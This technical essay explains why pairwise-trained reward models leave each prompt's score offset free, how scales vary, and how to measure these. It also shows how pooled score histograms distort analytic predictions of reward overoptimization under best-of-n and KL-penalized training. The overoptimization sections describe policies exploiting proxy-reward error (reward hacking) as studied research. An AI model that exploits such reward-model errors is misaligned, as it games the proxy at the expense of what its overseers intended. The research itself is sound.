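# Prompt-dependent offsets and scales in Bradley-Terry reward model scores

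## Reward scores and the predictions built on their distribution

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good the response is. Language model developers use these scores to pick the best of several responses and to train models towards responses that score well. Most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how scores turn into preferences. These comparisons determine the difference between the two responses' scores, but not the prompt's offset, a constant added to all of that prompt's scores. Both the offset and the spread of the scores can differ from prompt to prompt.

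Prompt-dependent offsets and scales don't change which of ten answers to one question scores highest, but they can distort the centre, width and tails of a histogram that pools scores from many prompts, along with any conclusions drawn from them. Several theories of how far one can safely optimize against a reward model take a score distribution as input, so their predictions are affected too.

### From comparisons to a score

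Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the usual recipe. Developers take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number. The training data consist of a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that a judge chose, and a response $y_r$ that the judge rejected. The judge may be a person. Many teams now prompt a second language model to do the judging, since human comparisons cost a lot. Training then adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the rule

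$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 between the two scores means even odds, a gap of 1 means the judge prefers the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Gaps are therefore measured in log-odds, but a single score has no such unit because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

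The AI developer Skywork demonstrates two of its 2024 reward models on a school arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more, and splits her apples equally among herself and her 2 siblings. One response divides 9 apples by 3 and answers 3 each. The other leaves Jane out of the division and answers 4.

| Reward model | Score, right answer | Score, wrong answer | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
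| 27 billion parameters | 0.5625 | -8.5 | 9.0625 |
| 8 billion parameters | 13.6875 | -9.1875 | 22.875 |

Both models score the correct response higher, by gaps that imply near certainty. The formula converts the larger model's gap into about a 1 in 8,600 chance that the wrong answer wins the comparison, and the smaller model's gap into a 1 in 8.6 billion chance, though the second figure should not be taken at face value. But the same correct text gets 0.56 from one model and 13.7 from the other, even though Skywork trained both on the same set of roughly 80,000 preference pairs. A score of 0.56 alone therefore doesn't show that the answer is good.

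A single constant for each model might account for part of that difference, and would be easy to correct. The harder case is within one model, where nothing in pairwise training forces a score of 0.56 on the apple problem to mean the same as 0.56 on a request for a poem. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) allows for this by defining a reward model as one that gives higher scores to preferable responses "for a fixed prompt". The definition doesn't cover comparisons across prompts.

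### Two ways to optimize against a score

In this literature, a policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. Optimizing a policy against a reward model means shifting probability towards responses with high scores.

The score is a stand-in for what people want. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish the proxy reward, the computable signal that the optimizer uses, from the true reward, the quality of the output by the intended standard. The true reward is usually unavailable, so experimenters often use the score of a larger "gold" reward model instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model of 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, and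 trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. The gold score is easy to measure, but it can have prompt offsets of its own because the gold model was trained on human comparisons.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simpler way to optimize. The policy produces $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, and only the order of the $n$ scores matters.

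Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the methods most relevant here, each training step samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, and then raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the best-known of these methods, also divides the difference between each response's score and the average by the group's standard deviation. These methods, too, compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt, so a constant added to all their scores cancels.

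### KL divergence as optimization strength

To say how true reward changes "as optimization proceeds", one needs a measure of how much optimization has taken place. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$. For one prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

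and researchers usually average it over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero if the policy has not moved, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that it used to give rarely.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as long as ties between scores are rare, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Best-of-4 comes to 0.64 nats, best-of-1,000 to 5.9 and best-of-60,000 to 10.0, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. The formula depends only on n, so best-of-4 has the same divergence on an easy prompt as on a hard one, whatever the centre and spread of their scores. Offsets and scales can therefore distort only the reward axis on a plot of reward against KL divergence.

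Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. They found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they point out that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to reward. Within a single method, KL divergence gave clean trends.

### Analytic models of true reward

Gao and colleagues found that as the square root of the KL divergence increased, gold reward first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They found a simple curve for best-of-n using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies their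 reinforcement learning curve to training methods that have no separate proxy reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold reward.

To get curves of this sort, someone has to run the optimization, measure true reward, and fit the coefficients. An analytic model instead starts from assumptions about how true reward and the proxy's error are distributed over the starting policy's responses, and derives what happens to true reward when the optimizer selects for high proxy scores. If the assumptions hold, you can use a sample of scores from the unoptimized policy, plus some idea of the error, to predict how much optimization will help and whether it will start to hurt.

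The simplest such model sets proxy reward equal to true reward plus independent error. A very high score then comes partly from quality and partly from error that happens to be positive. If true reward and error are both Gaussian, the share due to quality is the variance of true reward divided by the total variance. With a standard deviation of 1 for true reward and 0.5 for the error, 80% of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. In this model, true reward never starts to fall, however hard one optimizes. Gao and colleagues, who work through the model, conclude that the falling curves in their own results need a further cause. They think the main one is that optimized responses fall outside the range on which the reward model was trained.

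Much then depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, unlike a Gaussian tail, which is light. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty on KL divergence increases true reward without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but their true reward is no better than the starting policy's.

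Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, find a similar division for best-of-n when true reward is bounded. With Gaussian errors, true reward keeps rising with more samples. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exactly exponentially, the gain levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors true reward eventually falls back to that of a random pick. Even with Gaussian errors, best-of-n can do worse than a random pick if the errors have the largest spread on the bad responses.

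The spread of the distribution matters as well as its tail. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat the gold rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from one Gaussian. They derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward that is proportional to the Gaussian's standard deviation and grows with the square root of the KL divergence until the comparison data run out. Anyone using these predictions therefore has to specify the distribution's spread and tail, and will naturally look for both in a histogram of scores.

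### Which distribution the assumption is about

That histogram nearly always combines scores from many prompts. Suppose a policy's scores are Gaussian on each of three prompts, A, B and C, with means 1.5, 0 and -1.5 and standard deviations 0.5, 1 and 2. Pooling equal numbers of responses from each prompt gives a standard deviation of about 1.8. The best of four draws from a Gaussian is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so fitting a single Gaussian to the pool gives a predicted best-of-4 gain of 1.86. The actual gains on the three prompts are 0.51, 1.03 and 2.06, which average 1.20.

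If we add 10 to every score of prompt A, best-of-4 still keeps the same responses, and the average rise is still 1.20. But the pooled standard deviation rises to about 6, which raises the prediction to 6.1.

Pooling prompts also distorts predictions of true reward, because it makes differences between offsets look like error. Responses to the same prompt share an offset, so choosing among them cannot select for a higher one. In the earlier example, 80% of a gain in score is real. If true reward has the same average on every prompt and the offsets have a standard deviation of 1, counting the offsets as error lowers the formula's result to 44%.

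Scores from real reward models vary widely between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored the public HelpSteer2 set of rated responses with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings of the same responses. The constant that pairwise training leaves free for each prompt cannot fully explain this, since three of the six models were trained on ratings rather than comparisons. Whatever the cause, up to two thirds of the variance in a pooled histogram may be unrelated to the differences between responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n selects on.

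Published work differs in whether it treats prompts separately. Khalaf and colleagues have no symbol for the prompt and assume a single uniform distribution of proxy rewards. That assumption is harmless if it describes ranks within one prompt, but wrong if the ranks are computed over a pool of prompts. Aouad and colleagues likewise assume a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation for every prompt. Kwa and colleagues judged the tails of one reward model from 16,000 texts that each began with five random tokens, so their histogram mixes thousands of different openings. In contrast, Gui and colleagues rank scores within each prompt before averaging over prompts, and Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate how heavy the tail is for each prompt and use that estimate to choose how aggressively to select.

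Modeling the score distribution separately for each prompt seems appropriate for best-of-n and group-based reinforcement learning, because both compare responses to the same prompt. But scores for a single prompt are not always Gaussian. *AdaBoN* (2025) plots scores by prompt and reports that, for one pairing of language model and reward model, the great majority of prompts have a longer tail on the low side. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes single-prompt scores with two peaks on grade-school mathematics problems.

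The first step in analyzing a file of reward scores is to establish what training fixed, because that determines which features of a score can be meaningful. The next is to estimate each prompt's offset and scale, which requires repeated responses to the same prompt. Those estimates make it possible to interpret a pooled histogram as a mixture of prompts and to examine the shape and tails of the scores within one prompt separately. All of this is needed before choosing what to subtract from the scores and what to divide them by, and before using the result to make predictions about best-of-n, KL-penalized training and group normalization.

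## What pairwise training fixes and what it leaves free

The Bradley-Terry loss measures how badly a reward model $r$ predicts the judges' choices in $N$ pairs of responses:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big).$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

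Now add an offset $c(x)$ to every score of prompt $x$, and call the result $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For any pair of responses to that prompt,

$$\begin{aligned}
r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) &= \big[r(x,y_c) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r) + c(x)\big] \\
&= r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).
\end{aligned}$$

Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$ gives a new reward $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. The offset cancels in the score difference passed to the sigmoid, so every term of the loss keeps its value and $L(r') = L(r)$, even if $c$ takes a different value on every prompt. The result also holds when judges rank several responses at once. Each choice probability is then a ratio of exponentiated scores, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the offset multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels.

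The three prompts A, B and C from earlier have mean scores of 1.5, 0 and -1.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. Suppose the training set has one pair per prompt, with the chosen response scoring one standard deviation above its prompt's mean and the rejected response one below.

| Prompt | Scores of the pair | Gap | Loss | Scores after subtracting the prompt mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
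| A | 2, 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.5, -0.5 |
| B | 1, -1 | 2 | 0.127 | 1, -1 |
| C | 0.5, -3.5 | 4 | 0.018 | 2, -2 |

The average loss is 0.153 for both sets of scores. But if we pool the six responses, the highest-scoring one is a response to A under the original scores and a response to C under the shifted ones.

Longer training doesn't determine a prompt's offset. Let $d$ be the chosen score minus the rejected score. The derivative of a pair's loss is $-(1-\sigma(d))$ with respect to the chosen score and $+(1-\sigma(d))$ with respect to the rejected one. If every score were a separate number that training could adjust, gradient descent would raise the chosen score exactly as much as it lowered the rejected one, and the pair's mean would stay at its starting value however long training ran.

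### One free constant per connected component

Statisticians usually describe this with a comparison graph, which has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that someone has compared. The gap between two items' scores is the sum of the gaps along any path linking them, so if there is no path, no comparison bears on that gap. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, therefore require a connected graph to identify the scores, together with one constraint, such as a sum of zero. When the graph has several connected components, *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that each component needs its own constraint.

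Public chatbot rankings are the easy case because their scores have one free constant, which is harmless since it shifts every model equally. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a ranking in which users made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average.

In reward modelling the items are prompt-response pairs, and the usual comparisons are between responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues also point out that each response typically appears in only one comparison. With one pair for each of 80,000 prompts, there are 160,000 scores but only 80,000 gaps to fit, which leaves 80,000 free constants, one per prompt. These constants correspond to zero eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each combination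 of scores. According to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), the matrix for a connected comparison graph has a single zero eigenvalue, which corresponds to adding the same constant to every score. The graph here has 80,000 separate components, so its matrix has 80,000 zero eigenvalues.

Strictly, a prompt forms one component only if the comparisons link all its responses. If judges compare four responses as two separate pairs, the prompt has two components, and the data contain no direct evidence of how the first pair ranks against the second. That ranking depends on how the network generalizes.

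Comparing a response to prompt A with a response to prompt B would join their components and remove one free constant, so 79,999 well-placed comparisons would link all 80,000 prompts. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt and argue for comparing across prompts. But the judge would then have to decide whether a correct sum is better than a decent poem, and the meaning of the fitted offsets would depend on how the judge interpreted that question.

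### Scale and the consistency of raters

Unlike the offset, the scale isn't free, because doubling a prompt's scores doubles every gap between them. Suppose raters choose the first of two responses 73% of the time. The expected loss is 0.582 if the gap between the two scores is 1, but rises to 0.609 if we halve the gap and to 0.665 if we double it. The loss is lowest when the probability predicted from the gap matches the rate at which raters choose the first response, so with enough raters per pair, the loss constrains the scale as tightly as the order.

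The unit of the scores comes from an assumption about noise. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each response has a fixed underlying quality $u(x,y)$, each rater perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution with scale 1. The probability that a rater prefers one response to the other is then the sigmoid of their difference in quality, so score gaps are log-odds. If the noise has scale $b$ instead, the difference in quality is divided by $b$ before the sigmoid is applied. Sun and colleagues note that this constant can be absorbed into the quality values.

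That is harmless if $b$ is the same everywhere. If it varies by prompt, the best that pairwise training can recover is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{u(x,y)}{b(x)} + c(x).$$

Suppose an arithmetic problem and a request for a poem each have two responses, one of which is one unit better than the other. Raters agree closely about arithmetic ($b = 0.5$) and much less about poems ($b = 2$). They choose the better arithmetic answer 88% of the time and the better poem 62% of the time, so the fitted score gaps are 2 for arithmetic and 0.5 for poems. The arithmetic scores are four times as spread out even though the difference in quality is the same.

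The three-prompt example has the same ambiguity. Standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 could mean that quality varies little on A and a lot on C, with raters equally consistent on all three. They could also mean that quality varies equally on all three, with rater noise of 2, 1 and 0.5. Both accounts imply the same choice probabilities for every pair, so no number of comparisons within these prompts can distinguish them. The difference matters for predicting true reward, because selecting a high-scoring response gains more quality on C than on A only under the first account.

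Assuming logistic noise is also a choice. The Thurstone model assumes Gaussian noise, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two models usually fit very similarly in practice. They differ most at the extremes. A 73% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.0 under logistic noise and 0.62 under standard Gaussian noise, while a 99.9% preference corresponds to 6.9 and 3.1. The Bradley-Terry model gives strong preferences proportionally larger gaps, so the shape of the score distribution's tails depends partly on which noise model the developers assumed.

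Reading gaps as log-odds also requires that they add up. If raters prefer the first response to the second 73% of the time and the second to the third 73% of the time, the model must predict that they prefer the first to the third 88% of the time. With four responses, three gaps determine all six pairwise choice probabilities. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that don't fit together this way, the extreme case being preferences that run in a circle. The fitted scale is then a compromise between the inconsistent preferences.

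None of this affects best-of-n, because any increasing transformation of the scores keeps their order. But such a transformation can give their distribution almost any shape.

### Unanimous labels and growing gaps

The argument that the loss fixes the scale assumed that raters sometimes disagree about a pair. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't show disagreement. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.313, 0.127, 0.018 and 0.0003 at gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and no finite gap minimizes it.

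Statisticians have known the general condition for finite best-fitting scores since 1957. As Fang and colleagues state it, such scores exist only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. A pair with one label always violates this condition because one of its items is undefeated, and an undefeated item's score increases without limit.

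*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first and second options 1,000 times, which gives a good estimate of the gap between them. They compare the first and third, whose true gap is also 1, only once. The first option wins that comparison with probability 0.73, and the fitted gap is then plus infinity. With probability 0.27 it loses and the fitted gap is minus infinity, so the third option gets the highest score and a policy trained on these scores would choose it.

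In practice training stops first. For a single pair with freely adjustable scores, the gradient on the gap $d$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-d}$, so once the gap is large, training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to it. But a network shares its weights across pairs, so updates that widen the gap on a hard pair can also widen the gap on an easy one, far beyond what the easy pair's own label would produce. This may explain gaps as large as the one on Skywork's apple problem. If so, they reflect the training run and have little to do with how often raters err.

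In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this growth in networks of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The reward is the product of a final weight vector $w$ and the network's internal state $h(x,y)$. Over one pass through the data, the length of $w$ stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the distance between the internal states of chosen and rejected responses kept growing on average and varied more and more from pair to pair.

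The length of training therefore helps set the scale. Developers often make only one pass over the data because, as Zhu and colleagues note, the loss on unseen comparisons can get worse after that. Regularization also affects the scale. If we add $\lambda$ times the sum of the two squared scores to a single pair's loss, the gap that minimizes the loss is 1.6 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 5.2 for $\lambda = 0.001$. Label smoothing, which treats each label as less than certain, has a similar effect. If developers count every recorded preference as 90% reliable, the gap for a pair settles at 2.2 regardless of how good the better response is. So if one model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and another's have 4, the difference may be due to a training setting.

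### How a network fills in the offsets

The loss leaves $c(x)$ open, but a trained network still outputs a definite number for every response. Hong and colleagues describe the situation as a separate Bradley-Terry model for each prompt, all of which one set of weights has to represent. With a linear final layer the score is

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b_0,$$

where $b_0$ is a constant that some models include. It cancels from every gap, so its gradient is exactly zero and the comparisons never move it. A prompt's mean score is $b_0$ plus the product of $w$ with the average internal state over that prompt's responses. When training adjusts $w$ to separate the responses to one prompt, it shifts this average for all other prompts as well, and nothing in the loss corrects the shift.

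Because of this sharing, prompt means tend to reflect response quality. A network that has learned to reward correct arithmetic on many prompts will tend to give a high mean to a prompt whose responses are mostly correct, even though no judge compared them with responses to another prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that mean scores and mean human ratings correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 across the prompts of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. A prompt's mean score thus combines the typical quality of its responses with an offset unrelated to quality, and pairwise data alone can't separate the two.

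Pretraining probably influences the offsets as well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting reward models had nearly equal accuracy on data similar to their training data. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment compared rankings of responses to the same prompt, which offsets don't affect. Still, if the seed can change rankings even though the loss constrains them, I expect it to change the offsets too, since the loss leaves them free.

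### Penalties that centre the scores during training

Eisenstein and colleagues ran into the offsets because they wanted to combine several reward models by taking the minimum or the median score. Suppose three models have offsets of 0, 5 and -5 on some prompt, and the differences between its responses are small. The third model then supplies the minimum for every response and the first supplies the median, so the other two have no influence. The fix was to add a small multiple of

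$$\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

to each pair's loss. The penalty depends only on the pair's sum and the Bradley-Terry loss only on its gap, so freely adjustable scores can satisfy both at once. The sum goes to zero and the gap stays as it was.

Centring each pair's scores on zero fixes the offset by convention. If both responses to one prompt are excellent and both responses to another are poor, each pair is still centred on zero. The centring applies to the two responses in the training data, so the mean score of responses from a different policy may not be zero. On prompts outside the training set, the network has to generalize the convention.

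Hong and colleagues propose a similar-sounding penalty, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. They designed it to restrain extreme scores, and it improved accuracy on new prompts and on responses from unfamiliar language models. The penalty is the square of the mean score over a training batch. The three pairs in the table above have means of 1.5, 0 and -1.5, so a batch made up of them has a penalty of zero. The pair-by-pair penalty squares each pair's sum (3, 0 and -3) and averages the squares, which gives 6.

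This form of the penalty fixes the model's overall level and, when the batches are reshuffled, also weakly constrains the differences between prompts. For random batches of $B$ pairs, the expected penalty is the square of the overall mean plus the variance of the pair means divided by $B$. With the three-prompt variance of 1.5 and 128 pairs per batch, the second term is only 0.012.

The gradient that Hong and colleagues give for their penalty is proportional to each response's own score, which makes it the gradient of a penalty on individual squared scores, not on a squared average. Such a penalty would pull every prompt's offset towards zero and shrink the scale too. Anyone analysing a model trained with this method would need to check the code to see which version the training used.

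One of the alternatives in their comparison reverses the usual pattern, because its loss depends on a prompt's offset but not on its scale. It divides the score gap by $\sqrt{r(x,y_c)^2 + r(x,y_r)^2}$ before applying the sigmoid. For prompt A's scores of 2 and 1, the ratio is 0.45. Centring the scores to 0.5 and -0.5 raises it to 1.41, but doubling them to 4 and 2 leaves it at 0.45.

### Gradients that depend on representation distance

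Even with equally consistent raters and one training schedule, score gaps can grow at different rates on different prompts. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) splits the size of the Bradley-Terry gradient into the prediction error, $1-\sigma(d)$, and the distance between the network's internal states for the two responses. The gradient's size equals the product of these factors for the final layer, and the product is an upper bound for the rest of the network under a smoothness assumption.

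Suppose the model scores two pairs as ties, so the prediction error is 0.5 for both, but the internal states are 2 units apart in one pair and 20 in the other. The final layer's gradients then have sizes 1 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step of gradient descent on that layer widens the first score gap by 0.002 and the second by 0.2. The second change is 100 times larger because the distance enters twice, first in the update to $w$ and again when the new $w$ multiplies the difference between the states.

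Xie and colleagues confirmed that, among pairs with nearly equal prediction error, gradients grow with distance. On the benchmark RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. This makes sense, since a correct program and one with a single bug look much more alike than a refusal and a harmful answer do. Their remedy, NormBT, weights each pair by the inverse of its distance, relative to a running average, and improved accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5%.

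They measured gradients and accuracy, but not the spread of scores on individual prompts. Still, when labels are unanimous and training stops early, pairs that get larger updates should end up with larger score gaps, so I'd expect prompts whose responses look very different to have wider score distributions than prompts whose responses differ in one decisive detail. This reweighting of pairs can change the scale but can't determine the offsets, since every term in the loss still depends only on a score gap.

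### Regression on absolute ratings

Some reward models learn from ratings of single responses, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. Their loss is the squared difference between the score $r_j$ and the rating $h_j$. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split it, for $n$ responses to one prompt, into

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2, \qquad e_j = r_j - h_j,$$

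where bars denote averages over the prompt's responses. The first part depends only on differences within the prompt, and the second penalizes a wrong prompt mean. If raters gave prompt A's two responses 4 and 3, the scores 2 and 1 would have a within-prompt error of zero and a mean error of 4. Adding 2 to both scores removes the error entirely, while the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313 before and after. Regression also fixes the scale, in rating points.

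Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the second part by training otherwise identical models with and without it. They pooled responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. For models of 1.7 billion parameters, the kept responses had a mean rating 0.118 points higher when training included the correct prompt means. The model trained without the second part was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%. A third model, trained on prompt means shuffled between prompts, did about as badly on the pool as the model trained without any. So the gain came from the information in the means, and a model can lack that information and still rank responses to the same prompt just as well.

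Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that one can combine models trained on single ratings without adjusting for offsets. The loss does penalize wrong prompt means on training prompts, but this doesn't guarantee correct means on new ones. URM, a rating-trained model in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's comparison, had HelpSteer2 in its documented training data. On that dataset's validation prompts, differences between prompts accounted for a much larger share of the variance in URM's scores than in the human ratings. This may be because regression on noisy ratings pulls all predictions towards the average, so even small errors in the prompt means account for a large share of the remaining variance.

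## Measuring offsets and scales in a real reward model

Pairwise training does not determine each prompt's offset, but a trained reward model still has a definite mean score for every prompt. Measuring it takes several responses per prompt, because a single score of 3 could come from a prompt whose responses all score around 3 or from an unusually good response to a prompt whose responses average 0.

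### Collecting the scores

The prompts and policy should match those the analysis is about. For example, a prediction of best-of-n gains for a particular chatbot should use responses sampled from that chatbot at its usual temperature (which controls how random its sampling is), on prompts like those its users send. The mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores depend on the policy. The mean combines the prompt's offset with the quality of that policy's responses, and drawing more responses doesn't separate the two.

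The procedure is to draw $k$ responses independently for each prompt, score them, and save one row per response with a prompt identifier and the score. Repeated responses should stay in the file because removing them changes the distribution.

Scoring details can change the between-prompt share a lot. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that leaving out the end-of-text marker raised the share from 0.34 to 0.57 for the reward model URM on HelpSteer2. Another reward model, ArmoRM, has a share of 0.51 on its helpfulness output and 0.81 on its combined output.

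The standard error of a prompt's mean is $\sigma_x/\sqrt{k}$, which is half the prompt's standard deviation with 4 responses and 18% of it with 32. For Gaussian scores, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2(k-1)}$, or roughly 40% with 4 responses and 13% with 32. With 4 responses per prompt, the estimated scales would therefore vary widely even if the true scales were all equal. To check whether the true scales differ, one can split each prompt's responses into two halves and see whether the prompts with a large spread in one half also have a large spread in the other.

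### Splitting the variance

Write $\bar r_x$ for the average of prompt $x$'s $k$ scores, and estimate its variance by

$$s_x^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(r(x,y_j) - \bar r_x\big)^2.$$

If $\mu_x$ is the prompt's true mean under the policy, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_x(\mu_x) + \mathrm{E}_x[\sigma_x^2].$$

The pooled variance is the variance of the prompt means plus the average variance within a prompt. The between-prompt share is $\mathrm{Var}_x(\mu_x)$ divided by this total. In a large pool with equal numbers of prompts like A, B and C, the means have a variance of 1.5 and the average within-prompt variance is 1.75, so the share is 46%. Prompts like C supply 76% of the within-prompt variance, which the share doesn't show, so the individual $s_x$ are worth plotting too.

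In practice we only have the sample means. Each one misses $\mu_x$ by a random error with variance $\sigma_x^2/k$, and these errors spread the sample means out further than the true means:

$$\mathrm{Var}_x(\bar r_x) = \mathrm{Var}_x(\mu_x) + \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{E}_x[\sigma_x^2].$$

The fix is to subtract the average of $s_x^2/k$. The table gives the expected values for the pool of prompts like A, B and C. The uncorrected share is the variance of the sample means divided by the pooled variance of 3.25.

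| Responses per prompt | Variance of sample means | Correction | Corrected variance | Uncorrected share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.38 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.94 | 0.44 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 8 | 1.72 | 0.22 | 1.50 | 53% |
| 32 | 1.55 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 48% |

If all prompts had the same mean, the uncorrected share would still be $1/k$, so with two responses per prompt, half the variance would appear to lie between prompts.

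Adding prompts doesn't change the bias. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same correction to benchmark results, to separate differences between questions from the randomness of a model's answers. In a test on differences between two models with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. Wang divides by $k-1$ where the formula above divides by $k$, but the two corrections are equal because Wang's variances have $k$ in the denominator, as numpy's do by default, while $s_x^2$ has $k-1$.

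The corrected variance can come out negative when the true value is close to zero. Reporting the negative number is more informative than reporting zero when several estimates will be averaged or compared, because replacing negative estimates with zero biases the average upwards. Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole prompts with all their responses, because responses to one prompt aren't independent draws from the pool.

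A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, up to rounding. A language model asked to rate the same text repeatedly may give different ratings, which adds to the within-prompt variance. Averaging several ratings of each response reduces this added variance.

### Between-prompt shares in released models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated variance shares on the validation sets of HelpSteer2 (519 prompts, two responses each) and HelpSteer (378 prompts, four responses each). This is enough data to split the variance, but not to estimate the scale of any single prompt. The table gives the shares for their six core models, both with the original prompts and with every prompt replaced by one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond."

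| Scorer | Trained on | HelpSteer2, own prompt | HelpSteer2, fixed instruction | HelpSteer, own prompt | HelpSteer, fixed instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | comparisons | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | comparisons | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Tulu 3 | comparisons | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
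| URM | ratings | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| DPA | ratings | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Human raters | | -0.01 | | 0.26 | |

The HelpSteer comparison covered eighteen released models: fifteen reward models and three general language models prompted to give ratings. The largest had 72 billion parameters. Every model had a share between 0.45 and 0.65, so size and training method don't seem to matter much here. Two closed models prompted to give ratings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 0.60 and 0.55.

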